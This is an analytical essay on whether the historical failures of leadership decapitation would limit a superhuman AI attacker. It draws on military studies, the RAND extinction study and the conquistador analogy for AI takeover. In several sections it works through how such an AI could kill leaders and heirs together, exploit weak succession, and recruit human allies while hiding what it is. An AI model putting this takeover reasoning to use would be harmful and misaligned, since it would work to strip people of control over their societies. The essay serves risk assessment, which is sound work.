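# Which Historical Limits on Leadership Decapitation a Superhuman AI Attacker Could Overcome

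## What decapitation is meant to do and why it has failed

In military writing, decapitation means killing, capturing or isolating an enemy's leaders to defeat, paralyse or coerce the state or group they lead. Governments have tried it with bombers, commandos, hired killers and sponsored coups, and the results have mostly disappointed them. In *Operations Against Enemy Leaders*, a study for RAND, Hosmer (2001) examined 24 cases from the Second World War onward, including some that were planned but never carried out. By then, the United States had succeeded only once in directly attacking a senior enemy leader, when it shot down Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto's aircraft in 1943. Fidel Castro, Muammar al-Qaddafi, Saddam Hussein and Slobodan Milosevic had all survived American attacks. US forces have killed leaders since, including Osama bin Laden, but reaching the leader is not the only difficulty.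 Hosmer also found that a leader's death often brought no favourable change in what the enemy did.

Writers define decapitation differently. Jordan, in *Leadership Decapitation*, a book on terrorist groups, counts arrests and killings. Hosmer includes coups, rebellions and invasions as well. A broad definition also covers leaders who are alive and free but cannot communicate with anyone, because an army is little better off while its general cannot send orders than it would be if the general were dead.

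This history helps us judge whether an AI far better than any human staff at planning and analysis could disable a society by removing the people who run it. An optimist would read the failures as evidence that societies can survive the loss of their leaders, even against a much abler attacker. A pessimist would argue that the attacks failed mostly because human attackers were weak, so their failure gives little comfort against a superhuman one. To choose between these readings, we need to know what each attack was for and why it failed.

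### Four aims under one name

Hosmer lists the purposes of American leadership attacks as compelling a change of policy, deterring future attacks, deposing dangerous regimes and degrading the enemy's ability to fight. For judging success it helps to cut the list a little differently, into coercing a government, paralysing its armed forces, toppling the regime, and taking lasting control of the society. (Deterrence then counts as coercion about the future.)

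The 1986 American air attack on Qaddafi's residence in Tripoli aimed to coerce him into ending his sponsorship of terrorism. Hosmer describes three ways such an attack might work. The leader may die and be replaced by a more pliable successor, the leader may survive and give in out of fear, or the leader's death may set off a succession struggle whose winners need a respite badly enough to settle. All three require somebody on the other side who can agree to terms and enforce them, so killing a leader can make coercion harder. American officials considered bombing the Imperial Palace in Tokyo in 1945, and Hosmer judges that Emperor Hirohito's death might have significantly delayed Japan's surrender.

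Paralysis depends less on the enemy's politics, because the attacker only needs to stop the opposing forces from seeing what is happening, deciding what to do or passing on orders. The German invasion of Poland in 1939 came close to this, partly by accident. Warden's *The Air Campaign* (1988) recounts that the damage to Polish hangars and runways from German raids achieved little, but the same raids, together with attacks on railways, wrecked communications so thoroughly that Poland had almost no working military command from the start. A German army was already crossing the border and could make use of the confusion.

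*Does Decapitation Work for Regime Change?* (2026), by Anand Toprani and Dillon Prochnicki in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, treats toppling a regime as a separate objective from damaging its command and control, and examines only when killing leaders brings down the system they headed. In the 2026 war on Iran, American and Israeli forces killed the senior political leadership, but the clerical regime stayed in power. A regime's fall may require more than killing its leaders, as Toprani and Prochnicki's account of the July 1944 plot against Hitler shows. The plotters intended the assassination to trigger a coup, and had arranged to mobilise the Reserve Army, disarm the SS in Paris and Prague, and install a leadership they had already chosen.

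Lasting control is the most ambitious aim. Hosmer found that the surest way to remove a hostile regime was to invade, as the United States did in Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989 and Haiti in 1994. American forces occupied each country, broke up the security services that had kept the old rulers in power, and promoted elections. Even an invasion may not secure lasting control. In Gautam's *Interview with John Warden* (2009), Warden, who helped plan the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, said that the aims of that war, such as getting Iraq out of Kuwait, could be achieved whether or not Iraqis cooperated. He said that after 2003 every aim beyond deposing Saddam Hussein depended on Iraqis accepting it, and he doubted that an outside power could win that acceptance by force, at least in less than many decades.

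So the claim that decapitation fails needs to specify which aim it failed to achieve. The claim is also disputed for some kinds of enemy. Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, found that campaigns against insurgents were more likely to end quickly when governments succeeded in removing insurgent leaders. But an insurgency is much smaller than a state, so this result does not automatically apply to states.

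### Warden's five rings

The best-known argument for striking leaders first comes from Warden, a US Air Force colonel whose ideas, according to War on the Rocks, underpinned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War. In a chapter of *The Future of Air Power* (1992), he modelled a state as five concentric circles, with the enemy command at the centre. The other four, moving outward, are essential production (above all electricity and petroleum), the transport network, the population and its food, and the armed forces. *Out of the Web and Into the Revolution* (Riggins 1995) calls the five circles leadership, organic essentials, infrastructure, population and fielded forces, the names that later became standard.

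Warden argued that states mostly fight to obtain a concession, such as a province, a trade right or the end of an offensive. An enemy concedes either because its leaders decide they would lose more by holding out than they could gain, or because it is physically unable to continue. Only the command can make the concession, so he held that every attack is really aimed at the minds of the people in the centre. An attack on a power station, for example, matters because it affects what they expect about rebuilding costs and their own political survival. In his view, armies exist to protect a state's own inner rings or threaten another's, and an attacker who can fly past them need not fight them first.

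Warden also claimed that capturing or killing a state's leader had often been decisive, though he conceded that this had become harder in modern times. But he thought communications had become more important and were vulnerable to attack. Cutting them might also help an unpopular regime's domestic opponents to rise up. If the attacker could not reach the command at all, it would have to persuade the enemy's leaders by putting pressure on the outer rings. Warden preferred parallel attack, which means striking many vital targets at nearly the same time.

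A summary of the theory in *Airpower Reborn* says Warden did not intend the rings as a ranking in which inner targets always matter more, though people often misread them that way. The misreading is understandable, because the 1992 chapter calls command the most critical ring and then goes through the next most critical, and the next. But Warden held that every state has its own vulnerabilities, so he did not offer a fixed target list.

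Warden's earlier book, *The Air Campaign*, is hard to reconcile with this emphasis on the leader. He wrote that an exceptionally brilliant or stupid commander may decide a war, but that a modern staff can normally keep operations broadly on course without any particular commander. He therefore saw the staff system as the real centre of gravity, and its individual members as replaceable by other officers. He also thought that the damage from disrupting command would depend on tempo. Units in a slow, methodical campaign need little guidance from above and can operate for some time without any, but in a fast campaign even a slight disturbance of command may be catastrophic. The book already contains much of the case that critics such as the political scientist Robert Pape make against decapitation.

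### Five causes of failure

Five explanations recur in accounts of why leadership attacks did not deliver.

- Poor intelligence: the attacker does not know where the leaders are. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American aircraft bombed places where US spy agencies had wrongly located Saddam Hussein and other senior figures. Slate reported that the bombs got none of them, although one strike killed 18 other people.
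- Strikes that came one after another: the gaps between blows give the survivors time to fill posts and adapt. American drones killed al-Qaeda's second-ranking leader in August 2011, its deputy leader in June 2012 and the head of its branch in the Arabian Peninsula in June 2015, and Jordan found such groups still active afterwards.
- Communications that survived: reports and orders keep getting through. In August 1940 German aircraft destroyed a British radar station, the British sent false signals from the site so that it seemed to be working, and Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, called off the attacks on radar.
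- Successors who were ready: someone whom the others accept takes over before the organisation comes apart. US commandos killed bin Laden in May 2011, and Ayman al-Zawahiri was leading al-Qaeda by June.
- A public or elite that rallied: an attack from outside raises support for the people under attack. On 12 July 1993 American helicopters struck leaders of the Somali National Alliance, General Mohamed Farah Aideed's faction, in Mogadishu. Hosmer calls this a major error, because it dramatically increased support for Aideed and left Somalis motivated to kill American troops.

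Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. The radar case concerns a warning network, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of attacking a government's communications with its subordinates. Al-Qaeda's survival fits the second and fourth causes equally well, since months passed between the strikes and deputies were waiting to take over. Jordan instead attributes the group's survival to its bureaucratic structure, its popular support, and an ideology that did not depend on any leader to articulate it.

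Hosmer names another obstacle besides the five. For legal, political and humanitarian reasons, the United States restricted how it attacked, and a presidential order prohibits American involvement in assassination. Some leaders were safe partly because they had moved into residential districts. An attacker that ignored such limits would have had more options, so part of the historical failure rate reflects restraint rather than inability.

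### The superhuman attacker and the sorting test

The superhuman AI attacker in this comparison is an AI system that plans, analyses and coordinates better than any human staff, and acts for itself or for a small group. This is an assumption for the sake of argument, not a forecast, and it has two limits.

The attacker is not all-knowing, because some facts do not exist yet when it needs them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns* (Johnston 2010) recounts a Russian plot of the mid-1990s against the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, which failed because a late change of itinerary put him in a different car. Luck can also save a target. In 1916 the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa reportedly drank more than half a cup of poisoned coffee and lived. Of the 118 attempts on top insurgent leaders that Johnston collected, 46 (39 percent) succeeded. The sample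 leaves out operations whose targets had slipped away well beforehand, so the success rate for all the operations governments started was presumably lower. Better analysis would raise that rate, perhaps by a lot, but not to 100 percent.

The attacker also begins without an army, the one instrument that Hosmer found consistently successful. It may later persuade or hire people to fight for it, or build its own forces. The initial lack of an army matters most for follow-through, meaning the force or political organisation that takes control once the leaders are gone.

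We can test each cause of failure by asking whether it would still operate if the attacker had perfect information, timing and precision. Causes that would disappear are attacker's limits, which come from what past attackers could not know or do. The rest are structural limits, which come from how the target society is organised and remain even when every strike succeeds. The test is this reference's own, and neither Warden nor Hosmer uses it.

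The test deliberately gives the attacker more ability than the assumed AI would have, so its two possible results differ in strength. A cause of failure that persists against a perfect striker would also persist against a merely superhuman one, but if a cause disappears under the test, that shows only that better attackers might remove it. How close a real system would come is a further question. The test also covers only the perfect information, timing and precision needed for strikes. An AI might be just as far ahead of humans at persuading, bribing or impersonating people, and those abilities could influence officials' loyalties in ways that strikes do not.

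With perfect information, the 2003 strikes in Iraq would have killed their targets. The attack in Mogadishu might have killed Aideed too, but it is hard to see how his death would have calmed a city already turning against the Americans. A perfect attacker could also cut every communication link, but local commanders could still carry on if they held delegated authority, meaning permission given in advance to act when they lose contact.

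The test does not account for what the attacker wants. Most historical attackers wanted a concession or a new government. Warden notes that wars over an enemy's right to exist have been so rare that they are still named after Carthage. An AI that wanted a concession, such as being left running, would need a surviving government to deal with, as earlier coercers did. An AI that wanted to run a society permanently would need what Warden thought force could not supply in Iraq, at least while it depended on people to do the work. But an AI might want only a few days in which nobody could organise a response. Al-Qaeda could wait until June to install Zawahiri, but a government facing that kind of attacker might have a good successor who could not take over in time.

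## The optimist reading: societies do not depend on their leaders

Optimists would answer that a country can respond to an attack without its leaders, at least for a while, because most of the people who run it do not wait for orders from the top. The fullest version of this argument is in Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996), which asks why bombing so rarely forces governments to give in and treats decapitation as one of four strategies that air forces had tried. Pape expected decapitation to fail whether the attacker hoped that the dead leaders' successors would want peace, that domestic opponents would overthrow a weakened regime, or that armies cut off from the capital would collapse.

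His first reason, that leaders are hard to find and kill, does not help the optimist. American troops took days to find Manuel Noriega in Panama, even though they were searching on the ground. A superhuman attacker might not have this difficulty, so the optimist reading is stronger if it starts by assuming that the leaders are already dead or cut off.

### Why armies keep fighting without the capital

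Pape argues that national leaders direct little of a war. Modern forces are so large, scattered and complicated that nobody in a capital can get detailed enough information, quickly enough, to control the fighting. President Lyndon Johnson helped pick bombing targets in Vietnam, but he could not make the enormous number of daily decisions about ground troops, ships and tactical aircraft. National leaders mostly choose where and when to make the main effort. They sometimes approve others' plans and occasionally interfere in the details. Commanders in the theatre, the region where the fighting takes place, decide the rest.

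The link between the capital and the theatre can therefore be slow and carry little information. A major change of strategy takes days or weeks to carry out, so a short delay in delivering the order rarely matters. The order may also be very short, and can travel by landline, radio, courier or a face-to-face meeting. Pape compares strategic direction to a car trip. If the car will not start, the driver can borrow another, take a different road or go the next day. Moving and supplying an army in battle is more like running a railway, where heavy loads travel on a few lines to a tight timetable and a blockage causes lasting jams.

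Pape accepts that hitting headquarters, supplies and reinforcements behind the lines can do great damage when the front is moving. He quotes Field Marshal Erwin Rommel's complaint that Allied aircraft had almost completely paralysed the movement of his troops in France in 1944. This is close to Warden's view that disrupted command is most dangerous in a fast campaign. But Pape doubts that striking a capital can paralyse a whole country the way these attacks can paralyse a theatre.

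Commanders who lose all contact with their leaders often have delegated authority to act on their own. American regional commanders normally ask the Joint Chiefs of Staff before going beyond peacetime routines, but they may do whatever they think necessary to protect their forces, including moving them anywhere in their region. Pape accepts that dictators tend to forbid such independence, but argues that the complexity of war limits how far they can, and that their armies fight badly mainly because dictators choose officers for loyalty over skill.

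His example is the Stavka, the supreme command that Stalin set up during the Second World War. It could in principle intervene in any local decision, but its members recognised that, from the rear, they often could not get information quickly enough for detailed orders to be useful. When they wanted close control of a battle, they sent a member to the front with full powers to give orders in the Stavka's name. In 1941, when Stalin could not find out how the battle for Moscow was going, he sent Georgi Zhukov to collect information and issue orders on the spot.

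This is good evidence that even a very centralised state had to let people near the fighting make decisions. It is weaker evidence about decapitation, because Stalin was alive and Zhukov's authority came from him. If Stalin and the rest of the Stavka had died that year, Soviet generals would have had to work out whose envoys to obey, and we can't infer from this episode how that would have gone.

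An attacker who wants a concession faces a different problem, because the next leader may be no more willing to make one. Pape argues that outsiders exaggerate how far a war expresses one person's wishes. Governments personalise their conflicts to win public support, and the dissidents who give them intelligence have an interest in understating the popularity of the enemy leader's policies. Successors are also hard to predict. According to Pape, the most detailed study of the Soviet succession at the end of the 1970s hardly mentioned Yuri Andropov, Konstantin Chernenko or Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the next three leaders. Deputies in authoritarian states hide their opinions, so outsiders cannot easily tell what they would do with power.

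A superhuman analyst might well make better forecasts, so I put less weight on this argument than on the one about command. Some successors also give way. Yeganeh (2026), in *Why Decapitation Doesn't Necessarily Defeat a Regime*, applies Pape's reasoning to Iran but notes that in Venezuela, Delcy Rodríguez put up only token resistance to American demands after Nicolás Maduro's removal.

Pape's argument rests on little historical evidence. When he wrote, he knew of only one air campaign that had tried to bring down a government by decapitation, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. Aircraft attacked some 200 leadership and command facilities in a country with an unpopular ruler and a long history of coups, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power. But he also stayed alive, so the campaign cannot show what would have happened in Iraq without him. Most of Pape's case is reasoning about how large organisations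 work. That reasoning seems to me largely right, though War on the Rocks reports that critics often found his scheme of four strategies too mechanistic.

### What it takes for a regime to fall

An army might keep fighting while its government collapses, so the optimist also needs an argument about politics. Toprani and Prochnicki make one in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, based on three variables.

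Authority concentration is how much a regime relies on its leader to coordinate everyone else. Toprani and Prochnicki connect it to the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between authority based on a leader's personal charisma and authority based on tradition or rules. Charismatic authority ends when the leader dies, unless the regime has already transferred it to institutions.

A regime has elite commitment when enough of the people who control the instruments of power have their own reasons to keep it going. They may profit from it, believe in it, share the guilt for what it has done, or see no alternative. Toprani and Prochnicki think that regimes collapse when these people defect, and that popular uprisings are not the immediate cause. Pape agrees in *The Air Power Illusion* (2026). He argues that insiders desert a ruler when they believe that the ruler cannot protect them and that someone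 else can. A foreign air force with no troops on the ground can hardly ever offer that protection, and insiders who expect exile, prison or execution if the regime falls have good reason to stick together.

Pape had earlier applied similar reasoning to coups, which he found to be rare in wartime and absent from the early stages of wars. Plotters want to run the country afterwards, and if they seize power before the war is clearly lost, they may be blamed for losing it. Cutting a country's communications can even hinder a coup, since plotters need to talk to each other too.

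The remaining variable, succession capacity, is whether authority can pass to a new leader by a route that has worked before. Democracies get the most practice at this. Athens lost Pericles to plague in 429 BC, in the middle of a war with Sparta, and elected another leader, Cleon. But Pericles' cautious strategy had depended on his personal standing, and after his death the Athenians took the kind of risks he had avoided, ending in a disastrous expedition to Sicily. His death would therefore have served an attacker who only wanted Athens to make worse decisions.

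Toprani and Prochnicki think decapitation can topple a regime only if authority is concentrated in the leader, elites are already losing their commitment, and there is no tested way of choosing a successor. Even then, they expect it to take severe military pressure and somebody ready to exploit the opening. They consider this combination rare. One reason is that elite support tends to go only when the regime is visibly failing, so a dictator who is winning may hold all the power and still have that support. They think only Germany at the end of Hitler's rule clearly suggests a collapse of this kind, and they call it an extreme outlier.

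The conditions are also visible in advance, so a government that fears decapitation can prepare for it. Iran did so by giving its provincial commands authority to act alone, and its regime has survived the 2026 strikes. In December, *Tehran Games* (Azizi 2026) described the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, as consolidating power.

We cannot tell from one suggestive case and a few contrasting ones which of the three variables matters most, or whether a regime has to be weak on all of them before it falls. Toprani and Prochnicki also drew the variables from the same cases they use the variables to explain. Still, they identify limits that better intelligence and aim would not remove. A perfect strike on the leader would not, in itself, give the remaining officials a reason to defect or undo a succession procedure that they all accept.

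But structural limits can weaken without an attack. Toprani and Prochnicki think Xi Jinping has made China more vulnerable by concentrating authority in himself, purging rival centres of power and naming no visible successor, though the party and army still have considerable institutional depth.

### After Stalin and Mao

In both the Soviet Union and China, the dictatorship outlasted its dictator. Few rulers have dominated a state as thoroughly as Stalin did. After he died in 1953, three men took over, the leadership removed one of its members, the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria, and Nikita Khrushchev eventually won control, all without much bloodshed. Toprani and Prochnicki credit the Communist Party's deep institutions, security services that kept order, and elites who wanted the system to continue without Stalin. The regime survived, but it changed a great deal. Within three years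 Khrushchev had denounced Stalin, reversed major policies and released prisoners.

China's transition after Mao Zedong was rougher. Deng Xiaoping sidelined Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, and then held real power informally while other men led the party. One of them, Hu Yaobang, was purged, and another, Zhao Ziyang, was put under permanent house arrest after he declined to crush the Tiananmen Square protests. Toprani and Prochnicki conclude that the party had just enough structure to manage each crisis.

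Institutions may not be the whole explanation. In *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, an interview with Kuo (2022), the political scientist Joseph Torigian said that personal prestige, old grudges, backroom manoeuvres and violence had shaped both power struggles. Khrushchev obtained compromising material on his senior rivals' part in Stalin's crimes and gave it to Zhukov, who by then controlled the armed forces and used the material against those rivals in a showdown in 1957. Deng manipulated party rules and relied on his personal ties to the army, while Hua's greatest weakness was that he lacked the standing of the old revolutionaries.

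In a review of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, Shih accepts much of this but thinks the book goes too far in dismissing institutions. The party hierarchy held in both countries, so only a handful of people could compete for power. No junior county chief from an outlying province challenged the leaders in Beijing. Generals commanding hundreds of thousands of troops never tried to take the top job, because the principle that the party controls the army was deeply ingrained.

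I find Shih persuasive but only partly reassuring. The hierarchy protected these regimes by limiting who could fight over the succession, but that also meant very few people could settle it. Stalin and Mao each died in peacetime, and nearly all of those people were still alive and in their posts when the struggle began. The same caution applies to a wider study by Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports their finding that 87 percent of regimes whose dictator died in office stayed intact through the following year. The Soviet and Chinese cases are strong evidence that a regime can survive the loss of one overwhelmingly powerful leader, but much weaker evidence that it could survive a parallel attack that kills the leader and every plausible heir on the same day.

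### From states at war to AI

Pape wrote about states at war with other states, and Toprani and Prochnicki mostly did too. Using their work to argue that people could withstand a hostile AI relies on an analogy that is stronger in some parts than in others.

Extending the argument from armies to societies works best where it depends only on size and complexity. A large society is at least as hard to run from one office as an army is, so the deaths of its senior officials would not by themselves stop hospitals, power companies and town councils from working. The extension works less well where the argument depends on the kind of war. A Soviet general who lost touch with Moscow in 1941 still knew who the enemy was and what he was meant to defend. Local officials whose government had just disappeared might not know that an AI was responsible, or what they could usefully do about it. Pape's claim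 that late orders rarely matter also rests on how long armies take to move, so it gives no reassurance against an attacker that could achieve its aims in an afternoon.

A RAND study published in May 2025, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, applied a related idea to the whole species. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed. The team tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate.

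The hypothesis was strongest for nuclear war. The team judged that some people would most likely survive even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, because people live in too many places. The team was less sure about pandemics. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species, but the researchers could not rule out that an attacker would also reach the isolated communities that remained. The hypothesis was weakest for climate, because living all over the planet does not help if none of it is habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the researchers found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

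Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled the necessary physical systems, could get people to help it while hiding its actions, and could keep running without people to maintain it. The last condition is a serious obstacle at present, because an attack that killed enough people would probably also shut down the infrastructure the AI ran on. But the team thought it plausible that somebody would build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally. The study therefore concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis it set out to test.

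A more important limit for our purposes is that the team, Vermeer writes, was interested only in a complete wipeout, not in a global catastrophe or the collapse of society. A world in which every government had fallen and a few million people lived on would therefore count as a case of survival. The report warns that such survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster. Other RAND researchers have disagreed about how much comfort to take from human resilience. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Kalra stresses our species' past resilience, while Boudreaux and Alstott point out that extinction is not the only catastrophe AI could cause.

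The Existential Risk Observatory, a public-awareness non-profit, made a similar objection in its reply to the study. It asked why an advanced AI would confine itself to the three methods RAND examined, and doubted that researchers could predict the plans of something much cleverer than they are. Its main objection was that RAND should not have made killing everyone the test, since those who seize power seldom do it that way. It cited the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI that had taken control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time.

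The general point seems right to me, but the Dutch example is weaker than it looks. Pape attributes the surrender to the military situation. The Dutch still had substantial forces in the field, but their leaders had become convinced that these forces could not hold their fronts under continued German bombing. Germany had an invading army, which the AI attacker initially lacks. There was also still someone who could order a surrender. The queen and cabinet had left for London, but the commander-in-chief remained and ordered most of the Dutch forces to stop fighting. An attacker who had killed both the government and the high command might have had to obtain many smaller surrenders. The Observatory suggested that an AI could manage without its own army by manipulating people's beliefs or hiring them, though it admitted that this was speculative.

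The disagreement is partly about what has to survive. RAND studied the survival of the species, while Pape, Toprani and Prochnicki studied whether states and their armies hold together. Neither kind of survival guarantees that humans stay in control. In a survey of expert views on advanced AI, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer decide their own future. Most of the Dutch, for example, survived the German invasion of 1940 but lost control of their country. A state could keep its ministries and courts while an AI made the important decisions, or it could collapse and leave people running their own affairs town by town.

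Human dispersal protects most against extinction, because an attacker who wants to kill everyone has to reach everyone. It does less to keep people in control, because the scattered survivors would have to be able to act together or be too hard for the attacker to rule separately.

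## The pessimist reading: past attackers were too weak

Most of the attacks behind the optimist reading, like the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, failed too early to show how the target would have coped with a successful attack. A pessimist can therefore accept Pape's account of how armies work and still not be reassured much by the record. Hardly any government has faced an attacker who could reach its leaders at will and had a plan for what to do afterward, and the closest examples may be five centuries old.

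### The argument from the conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that small forces with modest advantages have occasionally conquered huge territories within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and within two years the Spaniards were ruling much of it through a puppet emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did, but he seized ports from which Portugal could control much of the Indian Ocean's trade. By 1513 he had taken Goa and Malacca, but his attack on Aden failed that year and he secured Hormuz only in 1515, so Kokotajlo is too generous in saying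 that he had completed his plan by 1513.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo disputed the belief that an AI that started in a laboratory with very little money could win only by becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks conquest rarely works that way. He calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", in which each victory brings allies for the next fight and defeated rivals may change sides.

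Better weapons explain part of the Spanish and Portuguese success, but Kokotajlo doubts they explain all of it. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, they probably would not have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than he did. Kokotajlo suggests that experience had also made the Europeans more cunning in diplomacy and strategy. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for generations, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar. No AI would have experience of taking over the world, but Kokotajlo thinks greater intelligence might substitute for it. He imagines humans with AI advisers fighting humans without them, until the advisers are the real rulers. This scenario is closer to an AI-enabled coup than to a war against robots.

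Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases cannot prove anything about AI. His summary of events in Mexico largely follows Cortés's own account, in which Cortés took the emperor hostage and governed through him. Historians have good reasons to doubt that account, and their doubts affect what we can learn about decapitation from the case.

### Two captured emperors

Cortés reached Tenochtitlan in November 1519. He later told the Spanish king that he had arrested the emperor, Moctezuma, within a week and had then ruled the empire for months. In *Burying the White Gods* (2003), the historian Camilla Townsend finds this very hard to believe. About 500 Spaniards were living among a quarter of a million people, who fed them and could watch everything they did. Cortés had men who could build ships, yet he sent nobody word of his triumph. He also had a legal motive for inventing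 an early surrender. The king could annex only lands that came to him voluntarily or through a just war. If Moctezuma had already submitted, the Aztecs who fought later were rebels.

Townsend thinks the Spaniards probably arrested Moctezuma in April 1520, when a larger Spanish force landed on the coast to seize Cortés for mounting his expedition without permission. Matthew Restall's *The Murder of Moctezuma* (2020) puts the arrest in May or June. Either way, the Spaniards held Moctezuma for less than three months, and open war began in May. He asked his warriors from the rooftops to lay down their arms, but they kept fighting.

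Moctezuma was dead by the end of June. Cortés wrote that a stone thrown from the crowd had killed him. Restall concludes that the Spanish captains murdered him, along with the captive rulers of Tetzcoco, Tlatelolco, Tlacopan and other cities, shortly before the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan by night. Townsend reports that between 400 and 600 Spaniards died in the escape, as did at least a thousand of their allies from Tlaxcala, a state long hostile to the Aztecs.

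If Restall is right, the Spaniards killed almost all the empire's top leaders at once, yet the war went on for another fourteen months. The Aztecs replaced Moctezuma with his brother Cuitláhuac, who led the resistance for eighty days before dying, probably of smallpox. Cuauhtémoc succeeded him and defended the city until it fell in August 1521. Aztec nobles elected each emperor from the royal family, so they had an accepted procedure for replacing a dead emperor and several candidates to choose from.

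The Mexican case so far supports the optimist, but a pessimist can reply that the Spaniards left capable heirs alive. In the traditional account, Cortés had also held Cuitláhuac prisoner but released him in the hope of calming the city. A better-informed attacker might not have made that mistake.

In Peru, seizing the emperor worked far better. Atahualpa had just defeated his half-brother Huáscar in a civil war when he agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca in November 1532. Pizarro had said he came in peace, but his men ambushed the emperor, killed his attendants and took him alive. The rest of Atahualpa's forces backed away. Kokotajlo thinks the strange weapons had probably frightened them and that they feared for the emperor's life.

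Pizarro spent the next few months giving orders through his prisoner. While captive, Atahualpa had Huáscar killed, which removed the other main claimant to the throne. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa in 1533, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local factions, and made Manco Inca their puppet ruler.

The emperor was more useful to Pizarro alive than dead because people still obeyed him. The Inca state was also unusually vulnerable at the time because it relied heavily on the emperor, its nobles had been fighting each other, and it had no settled way of choosing the next ruler. These are close to the conditions under which Toprani and Prochnicki expect decapitation to topple a regime. The two captures therefore fit the optimist's theory quite well, since the empire with a working succession fought on and the Inca empire, already divided over its succession, collapsed.

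This only partly supports the optimist, because Pizarro did not create those divisions and barely understood them when he arrived. An attacker who could study many states and wait for one to split would not have to rely on luck as he did.

### Disease, allies and later resistance

Some critics think the conquistadors owed their success mainly to disease. Matthew Barnett, whose objections Kokotajlo acknowledges, argued that epidemics had wrecked the Aztec and Inca empires and that the Spaniards defeated what was left. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, in the middle of Cortés's campaign. In the same decade, a disease that many historians identify as smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, and a civil war followed. Barnett thought a society that had lost most of its people would no longer have a working chain of command, so we could learn little from its conquest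 about how a healthy society would fare.

Kokotajlo at first partly accepted this objection, adding that his conclusion held at least in times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He pointed out that Albuquerque had no help from plague. Smallpox struck the Aztecs only after Cortés had won over the Tlaxcalans and Moctezuma was dead. Kokotajlo also argued that even if disease had reduced the two empires' strength by 90 percent, the Spaniards would still have beaten opponents about a thousand times their size, instead of ten thousand.

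The point about timing is good for Mexico. The argument from numbers is weaker because it assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population, which Barnett denied. In Peru, disease had already killed an emperor and his heir close together, which was much like decapitation. The empire survived as a state, but the civil war that followed left it vulnerable to Pizarro. Kokotajlo's best answer may be that ordinary wars and rebellions also leave societies vulnerable, since they too produce factions willing to side with an outsider.

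Townsend also doubts that disease decided the war in Mexico, because it struck the Spaniards' local allies as well. She gives the most weight to technology, including steel, horses, ships and printed books, and argues that some European expedition was bound to defeat the Aztecs eventually. This supports Kokotajlo against Barnett but undermines Kokotajlo's claim that the European advantage was modest. If she is right, Mexico shows what a large technological lead can do but not that a small one is enough. This matters less for an attacker assumed to be superhuman than for an AI only slightly ahead of its opponents.

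Historians do not agree on even that much. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* reviews recent books that reject popular explanations based on technology and disease and pay closer attention to what Indigenous people did and why. The title refers to William Prescott, whose 1840s histories of Mexico and Peru were apparently among those Kokotajlo read.

Indigenous choices mattered a great deal, because the Spaniards did only a small part of the fighting. Kokotajlo puts Cortés's force for the final assault on Tenochtitlan at about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. One could fairly call this a revolt by the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects in which some foreigners took part. Kokotajlo accepts these facts and thinks they support his view, because he believes small forces win by recruiting allies.

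Townsend argues that the allies stayed because they feared Cortés and because ships kept bringing him reinforcements. Cortés burned towns that resisted him and favoured those that submitted. Seven ships with men and supplies appeared off the coast in mid-1520, and three more followed early in 1521. During the siege the Aztecs captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, and many allies left. By Cortés's account, they returned just after messengers brought news of another ship, with powder and crossbows as proof. The allies could see that he had a powerful kingdom behind him, even though he had begun the campaign as an outlaw.

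An AI would find it harder to recruit allies than the Spaniards did. It could offer money, technology or help against a rival, but it would have no state like Spain behind it, and people might refuse to help if they knew what it was. It would have to hide its identity, make credible promises, or convince people that it was going to win anyway. The targets would also know more than the Aztecs did. Moctezuma's agents tracked the Spaniards closely, but he could not learn what Spain was or how many more ships it could send. Governments today have at least heard of the possibility of a hostile AI, and they know how the conquistadors treated their allies after the war.

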